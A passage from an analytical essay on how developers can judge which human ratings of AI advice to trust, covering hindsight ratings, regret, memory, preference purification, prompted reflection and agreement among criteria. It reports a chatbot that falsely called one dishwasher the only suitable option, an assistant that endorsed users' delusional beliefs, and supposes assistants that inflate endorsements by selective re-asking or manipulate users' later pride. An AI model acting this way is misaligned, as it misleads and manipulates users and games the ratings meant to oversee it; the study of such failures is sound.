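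The setting also left almost no room for luck. Unlike an assistant that gives business advice, the chatbot had a table of every product's features, and a customer who asked about resolution and then bought the wrong television had usually received bad information.

Even in the shop, hindsight was incomplete. People who bought nothing learned nothing about the outcome, so someone who left because the chatbot wrongly said that nothing was suitable never found out about the mistake. Buyers learned only about the item they had chosen. In one simulated case, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks the customer needed, one at $950 and one at $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 machine and called it the only suitable option. A customer who buys it will find that the racks adjust, and may be satisfied despite overpaying by $180.

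A simulation can fix this by revealing how every option would have turned out, which the researchers call oracle hindsight. In real life, the person who starts the business learns how it went, but not how the same year would have gone in the old job, and the comparison between answers A and B depends on both.

### Following people who act on advice

Studies that follow real users are still rare, and some work on "hindsight" does not involve outcomes. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), hindsight means the user's next message. If someone asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a paragraph and complains, the method uses the complaint to identify which words to discourage. This is a sensible way to learn from complaints, but the user has not yet acted on the answer.

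Gebreegziabher and colleagues came closer in their small study of everyday AI use by asking users for a second rating when they opened an email on a similar topic. They point out that such an email doesn't show that the user acted on the AI's answer or that the answer had any effect. About 69% of the conversations they captured concerned homework. When people did act, they often used only part of an answer. One participant took the attractions and hotels from an AI's travel plan but rearranged the schedule and checked prices elsewhere. If that trip goes well, it is hard to say how much the AI's answer contributed.

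The largest study so far is a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a health, work or relationship problem of their own, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the first group said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group.

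The researchers also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The difference was the same among people who had chatted about hobbies as among people who had discussed a personal problem. And at follow-up, the people who had discussed a problem were no better off than the hobby group on a combined measure from ten well-being questionnaires. A developer who had only the later ratings from people who had discussed their problems might still conclude that the advice had worked.

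The advice may still have been useful. Both kinds of conversation may have helped a little, and three weeks is a short time to change a career. People chose whether to follow the advice, so those who did may have been more ready to make a change. But the control group shows that people's approval of advice they had followed had little to do with whether it addressed their problem, which hindsight ratings alone could not have shown.

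### Regret as a measure

Regret is an attractive measure because it is usually unpleasant, so people have little reason to invent it. Its meaning was also clear in the shopping study, where returning a television without the required resolution was a reasonable response to buying the wrong one. But in other settings, regret depends on whether people notice that something has gone wrong.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among the cases where harm seemed to have occurred, they describe two groups of about 50. People in one group had sent messages drafted by the AI to partners, relatives or people they were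 dating, and often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". People in the other group had adopted elaborate false beliefs that the AI had endorsed, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

A developer who counted regrets would therefore find the first problem and mostly miss the second, which looks at least as serious. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings followed the same pattern. The share of thumbs-up was above average for conversations in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and below average for those in which people had acted on the AI's words in ways that did not fit their own values. Sharma and colleagues could see only what people wrote within a single conversation, so some of the believers may have changed their minds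 later. The difficulty remains while the belief lasts, because someone who thinks they have uncovered a plot will interpret later events in light of it.

Equal levels of regret are also hard to interpret. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, detected no difference between users of two personalised versions and a control group in how much they regretted their decisions or sharing information. Personalisation may have done no harm of this kind, or users may not have noticed the harm it did.

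### When good advice turns out badly

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result was partly luck. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think we could have predicted a result once we know it. Someone whose business has failed may show both by concluding that the advice to start it was bad and that the failure was obvious from the beginning.

A developer can check for hindsight bias fairly easily by asking the person to estimate the chance of success before they decide, and recording the answer. If the person said 60% and insists a year later that they always expected to fail, the developer can see from the recorded estimate that this is wrong.

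Outcome bias is harder to remove, because the result does affect how well the person's life goes. "Which answer served you better?" can mean "Which answer led to the better result?" or "Which answer was the better advice, given the odds?" An assistant should learn to answer the second question, because it cannot know the result when it gives the advice, but raters who know the result will find it hard not to answer the first.

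Whether luck cancels out over many users depends on what the label records. Suppose 1,000 people follow answer A, with the invented incomes used earlier: $60,000 in the job, $150,000 if the business succeeds and $40,000 if it fails. The true chance of success is 30%. If people judge only by income, 300 will say A was better and 700 will say B was. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives B a lead of about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 7/3, and the developer trains the assistant to discourage people from starting businesses. But the 300 gained $90,000 each and the 700 lost $20,000 each, so following A raised their average income by $13,000.

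The binary labels give the opposite result from the average because they count a large gain and a small loss equally. Each of the 1,000 ratings is an accurate report of how things turned out for that person. Recording the size of each gain or loss would solve the problem for people who care only about average income, but not for those who also dread the worst outcome.

### Choices that change the person

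Suppose running a business would make the person in the business case value independence more, while another year in the job would make them value security more. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for how good each life is by each set of values.

| | By the values they would have after running a business | By the values they would have after staying in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Life with the business | 7 | 3 |
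| Life in the job | 5 | 6 |

Whichever answer the person follows, A or B, they will later say it was right, even if they have forgotten nothing and are not deceiving themselves. The developer can therefore learn only which answer they followed from their hindsight rating.

Rationalisation can produce the same ratings without any deep change in values. People do not like to think that they wasted a year and their savings, so they may emphasise what they learned. Conversely, an exhausted person may wish they had taken the other path, whichever it was.

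A developer could look for these patterns by randomly giving half of a large group answer A and the other half answer B, then comparing their later ratings. If each half favours the answer it received, people are mostly endorsing whatever happened to them. If both halves favour A, that is much better evidence for A, because people whose lives have gone in different directions agree on it. The first result would not mean that the answers are equally good. The developer would have to decide whether to judge them by the values people had when they asked for advice, the values they acquired, or some other standard.

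The assistant can also change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers asked about this choice immediately after the conversation, so the shift may have been brief. If it lasts, a user who looks back after a year of confiding in an AI may rate the AI highly because it has changed their standard, or because they have discovered that it suits them.

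Hindsight simulation does not protect against this. Liang and colleagues assume in their mathematics that the conversation cannot change what the user cares about. On that assumption, an assistant cannot improve its hindsight ratings by raising false hopes. But an assistant that could persuade people to take pride in bold decisions whatever the result would still be rewarded for doing so, because their later ratings would go up even if their businesses did no better.

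### Pain as felt and pain as remembered

Hindsight also relies on memory, which can misrepresent an experience even when a person's values have not changed. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues demonstrated this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which still hurt but usually hurt less. The long trial therefore contained everything unpleasant about the short one, plus another half-minute of pain.

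The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. In a second experiment, 24 of 37 did. Most students remembered the long trial as less uncomfortable overall. The researchers explain this by a pattern they had found elsewhere, in which people remember an unpleasant episode roughly by the average of its worst and last moments, largely regardless of how long it lasted. On a discomfort scale from 0 to 14, the average student reported about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, but only 5.7 at the end of the long one. If we treat the reading at 60 seconds as the worst moment, the average of the worst and last moments is 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one.

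Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone would keep a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel. Six students also misremembered the long trial as shorter, and nine noticed no difference in length. But the other 17 knew it was longer, so at least seven of the 22 students who chose the long trial knew this when they chose it.

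Those seven or more students are the most interesting to a developer. They may have had no false belief about the length, yet most people would probably agree that they chose badly. We can say so because we accept that adding pain to the end of an episode, with no benefit, makes it worse. This principle is about as secure as the principle that any two dollars have equal value, but it is a small claim about what is good for people, and the researchers did not learn it from the students' choices.

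Hindsight becomes a less secure test of a judgement if a better memory is itself a benefit. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) considers doctors who could unnecessarily prolong a painful procedure so that it ends more gently. The patients would suffer more but judge the whole episode less bad. A doctor who learned from patients' later ratings would learn to prolong the pain. An assistant that learns from later ratings might similarly learn to manage how an experience ends. For example, it might help someone close a failing business with a satisfying farewell party, when telling them to stop six months earlier would have served them better.

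Kahneman changed his mind about which kind of experience matters. In 1999 he argued that people's real happiness over a period is the sum of how they feel from moment to moment. He thought governments should increase good moments and reduce bad ones even if people did not describe themselves as any happier afterwards. Later he came to think that people's satisfaction with their lives as they remember them may matter more. The cold-water results, which had separated pain as it is felt from pain as it is remembered, had not changed. He weighed the two differently, and he could not have found out which weighting was right by measuring pain or memory further.

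A diary of daily moods and a later rating could easily disagree about the year in business too. Suppose the person was anxious on most days, but the last month was a relief and they now tell the story with pride. The diary would favour answer B, while the rating after a year favours A. The developer could collect both, but would then have to resolve this conflict as well.

### Which later date should count

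The simplest reply to some of these problems is to wait until more of the consequences are known. Liang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for waiting. Suppose each month counts γ times as much as the month before, where γ is less than 1. If evaluators see the outcomes for N months after the starting month, the unseen months can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the possible range of total value. With γ = 0.9, this is about 25% after one year and 2% after three. By waiting long enough, evaluators can therefore get as close as they like to a judgement of the whole future.

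The proof relies on the same assumption of fixed preferences, and the longer a developer waits, the less plausible it becomes. Waiting also gives memories more time to fade. Suppose, to extend the business case, that the person follows answer A and looks back on five occasions:

| When the person looks back | What has happened | Score for A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | The first customers have arrived | +2 |
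| After 11 months | The savings are nearly gone | −2 |
| After 1 year | The business has failed, and the person is glad to have tried | +1 |
| After 5 years | Former colleagues have had promotions that the person missed | −1 |
| After 20 years | The person regards the business as the bravest thing they ever did | +2 |

The score changes direction at every step, although the person knows more about the consequences each time. The last score draws on the most complete information, but it comes from someone who may barely remember the anxiety of the eleventh month. Averaging the five scores gives +0.4, but a developer who left out the last one would get zero. The person at 11 months also knows well what it is like to run out of money, so the early scores differ from the later ones in more than how little the person knew.

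Real studies show smaller changes of the same kind. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who had discussed a personal problem felt worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), compared AI that tried to build a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points on average, but the benefit shrank with repeated sessions, and their psychological and social health did not improve. A developer who measured mood after the first session would rate the relationship-seeking AI higher than one who measured health after a month.

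A definite goal can settle when to ask for the later opinion. The shopper needs to know only whether the television has 8K resolution, so the developer should ask after they have unpacked it and checked. If the person in the business case wants to earn more in five years than the job would pay, the developer should compare the two incomes after five years, and a moment of pride at year 20 is irrelevant. But if they ask only whether they should leave their job and start a business, the question does not specify a date. The developer could ask them which future opinion they would want to count, but their answer may differ before and after the business fails.

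## Whether consistency or considered endorsement certifies a judgement

If neither facts nor hindsight can show which of a person's ratings to trust, a developer might look for the rating the person would still give after reasoning correctly. Failing that, the developer might show the person their conflicting ratings and let them decide.

### Purified preferences

Economists who take the first approach practise what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the analyst takes it as a sign of error when a person's choices break the rules of consistency that economists regard as rational. The analyst then works out what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, and uses these purified preferences to judge what is good for them.

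An inconsistency between two judgements doesn't show which one is biased. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, so it seems irrational that describing the choice differently more than doubled the price. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

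Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, met the same problem in his own answers to two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Like many people, Savage preferred the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. His own theory, expected utility, rules out this pair of preferences. It gives each outcome a value and weights that value by the outcome's probability. Let winning nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth 1, and $2,500,000 be worth v. The first preference implies that 1 > 0.89 + 0.1v, so v is below 1.1. The second implies that 0.1v > 0.11, so v is above 1.1.

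Savage redescribed each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets. In both choices, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so he set them aside. With the other 11, both choices came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to the safer option in the second choice and wrote that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues point out that Savage added a third judgement to the two that conflicted, and trusted it more. Someone who would take the 10-in-11 gamble could satisfy the theory equally well by reversing the first choice instead. More generally, if a rule forbids holding two judgements together, a person can obey it by dropping either one.

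### Whether correct reasoning gives one answer

Purification also assumes that a person would reach a single ranking if they made no errors. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They give the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still has to decide how much each matters. If his reasons don't settle that, he can take whichever item catches his eye without making an error in reasoning.

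Even if SuperReasoner had to rank every pair of options, arbitrarily if necessary, an arbitrary ranking wouldn't show what is best for the real Joe. Thoma makes the same point about her cafeteria customer.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats people as if each had an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. They know of no psychological theory that supports this picture. A psychologist can explain Joe's choices by showing how the display directs his attention and how attention changes the weight he gives to pleasure and health. Labelling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. But reflection probably evolved to support the older automatic processes, so there is no obvious reason to expect it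 to produce a complete ranking by itself.

Their criticism also applies to quite sophisticated methods. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient had earlier given inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model in which the patient gives some probabilities too much or too little weight, then replaces those weights with the true probabilities. This treats the patient as if they had false beliefs about the odds. But people who answer Allais's questions have just read the odds, and presumably believe them.

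Infante and colleagues don't object if the doctor describes this more modestly as fitting untidy data to a usable model. An economist mapping unemployment has to do something similar with people who have two homes. A developer could likewise reduce three conflicting ratings to one number for convenience, but could not then claim to have corrected a mistake.

The objection is persuasive against purification as a general method, but it doesn't show that purified preferences never exist. If the cake would make Joe seriously ill, SuperReasoner would surely take the fruit wherever it was displayed.

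### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that Joe really prefers fruit. Joe can confirm or dispute this account of what matters most to him. Hausman also treats such preferences only as evidence of what is good for Joe, because he doesn't think satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well.

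Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, responded by adding to the story. Their Joe also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In front of the mirror, he regrets having eaten cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Someone suggested that Joe could say which situation best represents his true self. They replied that his answer would probably depend on where he was when he gave it.

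Hausman's reply still works for people whose wishes nearly all agree. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches tries to define this group more exactly. Joe has a "value commitment" to his health if he cares about it, thinks on reflection that he has good reasons to, and continues to do so across different situations. He can then judge the cake by whether it fits a plan based on that commitment. This requires no inner agent, because the commitment is a real and lasting part of Joe's psychology.

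DesRoches accepts that many choices don't involve such a commitment. Some choices involve two that conflict, as when the person in the business case has wanted both independence and security for ten years. DesRoches reasonably treats Joe's commitment to his health as evidence of what is good for him, but a commitment to a miserable career can be equally stable.

### Coherence without an inner agent

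The philosopher Lukas Beck gives a more general defence of purification. He distinguishes reasoning correctly, which is a process, from having beliefs, intentions and preferences that fit together, which someone could achieve by luck or with a friend's help. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as the ones they would have if their attitudes all fitted together but otherwise stayed as close as possible to their actual ones. No process inside the person needs to have already produced these preferences.

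Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, knows that the choice is up to him, and still intends to take the cake. His attitudes are inconsistent. He can make them consistent with a single change, by giving up either his intention to take the cake or his intention to stay healthy.

Beck accepts that there can be ties like this and suggests breaking them with widely shared views about welfare, such as that health is usually good for people. He also needs a principle connecting the coherent Joe to the actual one, and proposes that if the coherent Joe's preferences are a good guide to that Joe's welfare, they are also a good guide to the actual Joe's. He finds this intuitively plausible, and it may be.

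On Beck's account, the idea of a purified preference doesn't depend on doubtful psychology. But the account doesn't show that consistency alone could correct a label, because his tie-breaker is a claim about what is good for people. Most people would accept his claim about health, but it is much harder to find one they would accept about leaving a job.

The consistency requirement that Joe breaks applies only to attitudes held at the same time. Someone who favours answer A today and answer B next month may be coherent on both days, so there may be no inconsistency to repair. The developer could treat all three ratings in the business case as if the person held them at once. The smallest change that would make them consistent is then to reverse the informed rating, since the other two favour A. But this is majority voting again, and adding two more versions of the failure statistics would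 reverse the result.

### Letting people correct themselves

Savage decided for himself which of his choices was wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, the chance to do the same. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule that the person wants to follow and the person would not stand by it after understanding the conflict. The experiment had three stages:

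1. Participants considered six rules, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C". For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. This could affect their pay.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules in them.
3. The researchers showed them each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

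The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A". Anyone who adopted rules just to please the researchers or save effort should have adopted these too. On average, about 85% of participants adopted each real rule and 11% adopted each opposite. Wanting to follow a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

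Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online version, focused on the independence rule, with 500 people. Under this rule, someone who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. Savage's original answers broke this rule. The table shows what people in both studies did about their conflicts.

| Response to a conflict | Six rules, laboratory | Their opposites, laboratory | Independence rule, online | Its opposite, online |
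|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| Made changes of some other kind | 3% | 11% | 5% | 6% |

The laboratory results are fairly good evidence that many people regard their own inconsistent choices as mistakes. Participants sided with the sensible rules much more often than with their opposites, and so did those who had adopted both a rule and its opposite.

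The online results are more worrying for a developer. Online participants were just as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of the independence rule as to fit the rule itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that these participants were less attentive, and those who adopted the opposite rule did tend to understand the instructions less well. But many people who rate AI answers also work online. Changing choices to fit the rule was not a sign of careful thought either. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. For people who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%.

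### What people's revisions show

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) described the same hypothetical retirement investments to 596 Cornell students in seven ways, rather than asking them to adopt rules. When a student's answers to two descriptions conflicted, the researchers showed the student both on a computer and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the choices should be the same. Students could change either answer, both or neither.

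Of these students, 237 repeated the experiment two to four weeks later. At the start of the first session, they gave conflicting answers in 22.4% of the cases where a conflict was possible. By the end of the second, this rate had fallen to 8.4%. The researchers asked them to reconsider conflicting pairs of answers and some pairs that already agreed. The students made 46.0% of the conflicting pairs consistent, but revised only 1.9% of the pairs that agreed.

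This comparison shows that students didn't change their answers just because someone questioned them. It is less useful for detecting a wish to look consistent, because the screen told students whether their two choices matched. A student who wanted to look consistent would change the conflicting pairs and leave the matching ones alone.

The researchers used the second session to check whether students were moving towards stable preferences. If so, their revised choices should agree across the two sessions more often than their original ones did. Agreement was 68.1% for the original choices and 72.2% for the revised ones, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance but is small compared with the fall in conflicts. Most students saw different sums of money the second time, which explains some of the disagreement. Among those who saw the same sums, agreement was 72.5% for the original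 choices and 77.7% for the revised ones. Many students may therefore have settled on one consistent set of choices in the first session and a different one in the second.

Students said that 45.7% of their revisions corrected a mistake in their first choice. For another 38.4%, they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues take this answer to mean that thinking helped students understand their preferences. But it could be literally true, in which case the procedure partly created the preferences it was supposed to reveal.

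The design of the revision screen can also matter. When students had ranked investments in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the computer invited them to put the three in order or tick a box labelled "I do not want to rank these options!" Putting them in order automatically removed the circle. The share of possible circles that occurred fell from 38.1% to 5.3%, but students could explain why they might reasonably keep a circle only after they had refused to rank the options.

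*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments of this general kind as involving some "education" or "preaching". Some education seems unavoidable, since people can't endorse or reject a rule they don't understand. But explaining a rule clearly enough for people to understand it may also make it sound like the right answer.

### People who keep the conflict

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study, people left more than a third of their conflicts with the six rules unresolved. Some people were probably tired, since the share of conflicts left alone rose from 31% at the first opportunity to revise to 40% at the last. In another version, which gave people more conflicts to review, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

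Others may not have understood the problem. The most popular rule, which 90% of participants adopted, was to choose any lottery that gives a better chance of winning more than any given sum. Yet participants left unresolved 49% of their conflicts with this rule, compared with 17% for the rule against circular choices. It is hard to believe that they left these conflicts because they wanted to win less money.

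But some people seem to keep a conflict because they see nothing wrong with it. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had kept different answers, the students said in 56.8% of replies that the situations were different enough to justify it, and in another 24.9% that some of the options were equally good.

Students broke one of their rules about as often at the end (14.2% of possible cases) as at the beginning (13.9%). The rule requires people to take the same risks later in life whether or not they have previously given up a safe option. Perhaps the students never understood it, but they may also have had a good reason to break it. Someone who has given up a secure job to start a business might reasonably feel differently about the next gamble from someone who never had a secure job to give up. A developer who discards unresolved conflicts as noise would discard that reasonable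 opinion along with those given by people who were tired or confused.

### Comparing perspectives

A person could also learn from a conflict without removing it. In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) propose that one situation is better than another if people in it are aware of more of the contexts in which they might face a choice. An earlier version, *The View from 'Manywhere'*, gives the final say to the person's ability to confront their own conflicting judgements from different contexts, rather than to an outside planner or the person's view at the moment.

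In the business case, the assistant might describe how the plan looks when the person is first excited about it, how it looks after they read the failure statistics, and how former owners see it years later. The person would then weigh these views. This seems a good way to give advice, but it is less useful for producing a label, because the proposal ranks situations by how much people know about their possible perspectives and doesn't rank answers A and B. The assistant also has to choose which perspectives to describe, since nobody could consider every mood and circumstance in which they might think about a job.

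Lecouteux and Mitrouchev separately suggest a condition they call consumer autonomy, a weaker form of consumer sovereignty under which a person's choice has authority only if they know what is influencing it. The vote for Smith fails this condition because the voter doesn't know that Smith's visibility is influencing the choice.

A developer could partly test for this by telling raters that they tend to favour longer answers and asking them to rate again. Raters who no longer prefer the longer answer were probably influenced by its length in a way they don't accept. Those who still prefer it may have a good reason, such as wanting more detail.

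The condition is attractive because it excludes hidden influences without requiring a view about what is good for the rater. But it doesn't resolve conflicts between judgements whose influences are all known. The person in the business case may realise that the statistics frightened them and stand by the −1, then realise a year later that pride affects their memories and stand by the +1. People can also be wrong about what influences them, so their report is not enough to show that a rating meets the condition.

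### Endorsing an endorsement

If the developer asks the person which rating to trust, the answer, like Bernheim and Rangel's meta-choice, is one more judgement that needs a reason. Asking whether the person also endorses that answer starts a regress.

The regress is harmless if the person always gives the same verdict. The table shows two invented patterns of answers to the question "Which of your ratings should we trust?"

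| When the developer asks | First person trusts | Second person trusts |
|---|---|---|
| At once, after describing the three conditions | The informed rating | The immediate rating |
| After the statistics | The informed rating | The informed rating |
| A year later | The informed rating | The hindsight rating |

The first person favours the informed rating even when excited about the business or glad to have tried it. Further questions would probably add little, and the person has given the developer a good reason to train the assistant towards B. The second person trusts whichever rating matches their present state of mind. Asking them to endorse their endorsements is likely to reproduce the disagreement at each level.

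Even the first person's verdict certifies the label only if people's settled opinions about their own judgement are a good guide to their interests. That is often plausible, but a stable opinion can still be a poor guide. For example, the chatbot users who adopted elaborate false beliefs might endorse their own way of weighing evidence whenever someone asked.

### When an AI prompts the reflection

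An AI assistant could make this kind of reflection easy by pointing out conflicts and asking people to reconsider. It would also control which conflicts they see, how it describes them and when it stops asking.

The last of these alone can determine the result. Suppose a user is torn between A and B, and has a 40% chance of endorsing B each time they reconsider, regardless of what they said before. If the assistant asks once, it will record an endorsement of B 40% of the time. If it asks up to three times and stops as soon as the user endorses B, it will record one about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). The assistant need not say anything false, and every endorsement it records may be sincere. A developer who rewards an assistant for getting its advice endorsed could train it to do this without meaning to.

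The developer can prevent this problem by fixing the number of questions in advance. To look for other kinds of steering, the developer could randomize whether the assistant presents the case for A or B first. The developer could also borrow Nielsen and Rehbeck's use of opposites by having the assistant present "trust your first reaction" to some users and "trust your later judgement" to others, with equally good arguments. If users mostly endorse whichever principle they hear, their endorsement is weak evidence for either.

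These tests compare one way of prompting reflection with another. They can't show what the user would think without any influence, because someone who reflects alone is also affected by their mood and by what they remember. The assistant could warn users that its questions may sway them, which would help to meet Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's condition. But suppose a user knows that the questions encourage caution and still chooses the cautious answer. They may have adjusted for the influence by the right amount or by too little, and the developer can't tell which without some idea of how cautious this person ought to be.

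## Whether agreement among imperfect criteria can certify a label

Information can frighten people, people looking back tend to favour whatever they did, and the results of reflection can depend on who prompts it. Because these problems differ, a developer might hope that the criteria can make up for one another's weaknesses. If several criteria that fail in different ways all give the same answer, it would be quite a coincidence for them all to be wrong. Triangulation means treating such agreement as evidence that the criteria track the same thing.

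### Independent and shared errors

Suppose that three criteria each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time, more often than any single criterion. All three are wrong on only 0.8% of questions (0.2³), so when they agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. A developer could keep only the unanimous labels, discard the other 48%, and have nearly clean training data without any theory of what is good for people.

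Now suppose each criterion is still right 80% of the time, but all three are wrong in the same cases, perhaps because they rely on the same misleading fact.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| How often all three agree | 52% | 100% |
| How often the majority is right | 89.6% | 80% |
| How often a unanimous verdict is right | 98.5% | 80% |

A developer who sees only how often the criteria agree will prefer the second set, even though it is worse. Agreement alone therefore does not measure accuracy.

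Real criteria probably fall somewhere in between. The three ratings in the business case come from one person, who brings much the same temperament to each. If they have never noticed how much they depend on the company of colleagues, they may overlook it when they first read the advice, when they read the failure statistics, and when they look back.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

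A developer who knew the right answers could simply count each criterion's errors. Statisticians have also found ways to estimate error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known method in 1979, and *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes a version of it for computer programs that sort examples into classes. It works roughly like this:

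1. Guess the right label for each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each criterion's error rates by comparing its answers with the guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to the criteria that seem to make fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

It may seem impossible to learn anything this way, since the method checks guesses against other guesses. A simple case shows how it can work. Code each criterion's answer as +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. For any two criteria, multiply their answers to each question and take the average. This agreement score equals the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Let p₁ be the first criterion's accuracy and p₂ the second's. If their errors are independent, and each criterion is equally accurate whichever answer is better, the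 score is:

s₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose the developer observes scores of 0.48 for the first and second criteria, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. Multiplying the first two scores and dividing by the last leaves only the first criterion's accuracy:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

If 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, the first criterion is right 90% of the time. The other scores then imply that the second is right 80% of the time and the third 70%. The developer has worked out all three accuracies without seeing any of the right answers.

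But 0.64 also has a negative square root. If 2p₁ − 1 is −0.8, the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the criteria would produce the same scores. Agreement rates therefore can't distinguish three criteria that are usually right from three that are usually wrong. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) calls this ambiguity inherent in the problem and resolves it by assuming that more than half of the criteria are more accurate than chance.

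The wrong solution can occur in practice. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) examines methods for combining several people's outlines of structures in medical scans. It cites a test by Van Leemput and Sabuncu in which one version of the method settled on the wrong solution in more than 20% of cases, with as many as 37 raters.

The assumption that most raters beat chance is easy to accept for medical scans, because doctors can later check many of their judgements by other means. It also seems safe for most everyday advice. It is less safe for decisions that change the person, where people may later approve of whatever they did. If most users follow bad advice and later endorse it, hindsight judgements will be less accurate than chance on those questions, and judgements based on other criteria that reward the same satisfaction may be too.

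The method also needs enough criteria. Two criteria give only one score, and 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as 98% and 75%. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two medical tests can be enough if researchers use them on two groups of patients with different rates of disease. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, and their shares must add up to 100%, so each group supplies three separate figures. The two groups together supply six, which matches the number of unknowns: the rate of disease in each group and two error rates for each test. This works only if each test has the same error rates in both groups. A developer could compare people asking about new businesses with people asking about savings accounts, but would have to assume that failure statistics and interest rates distort judgement equally.

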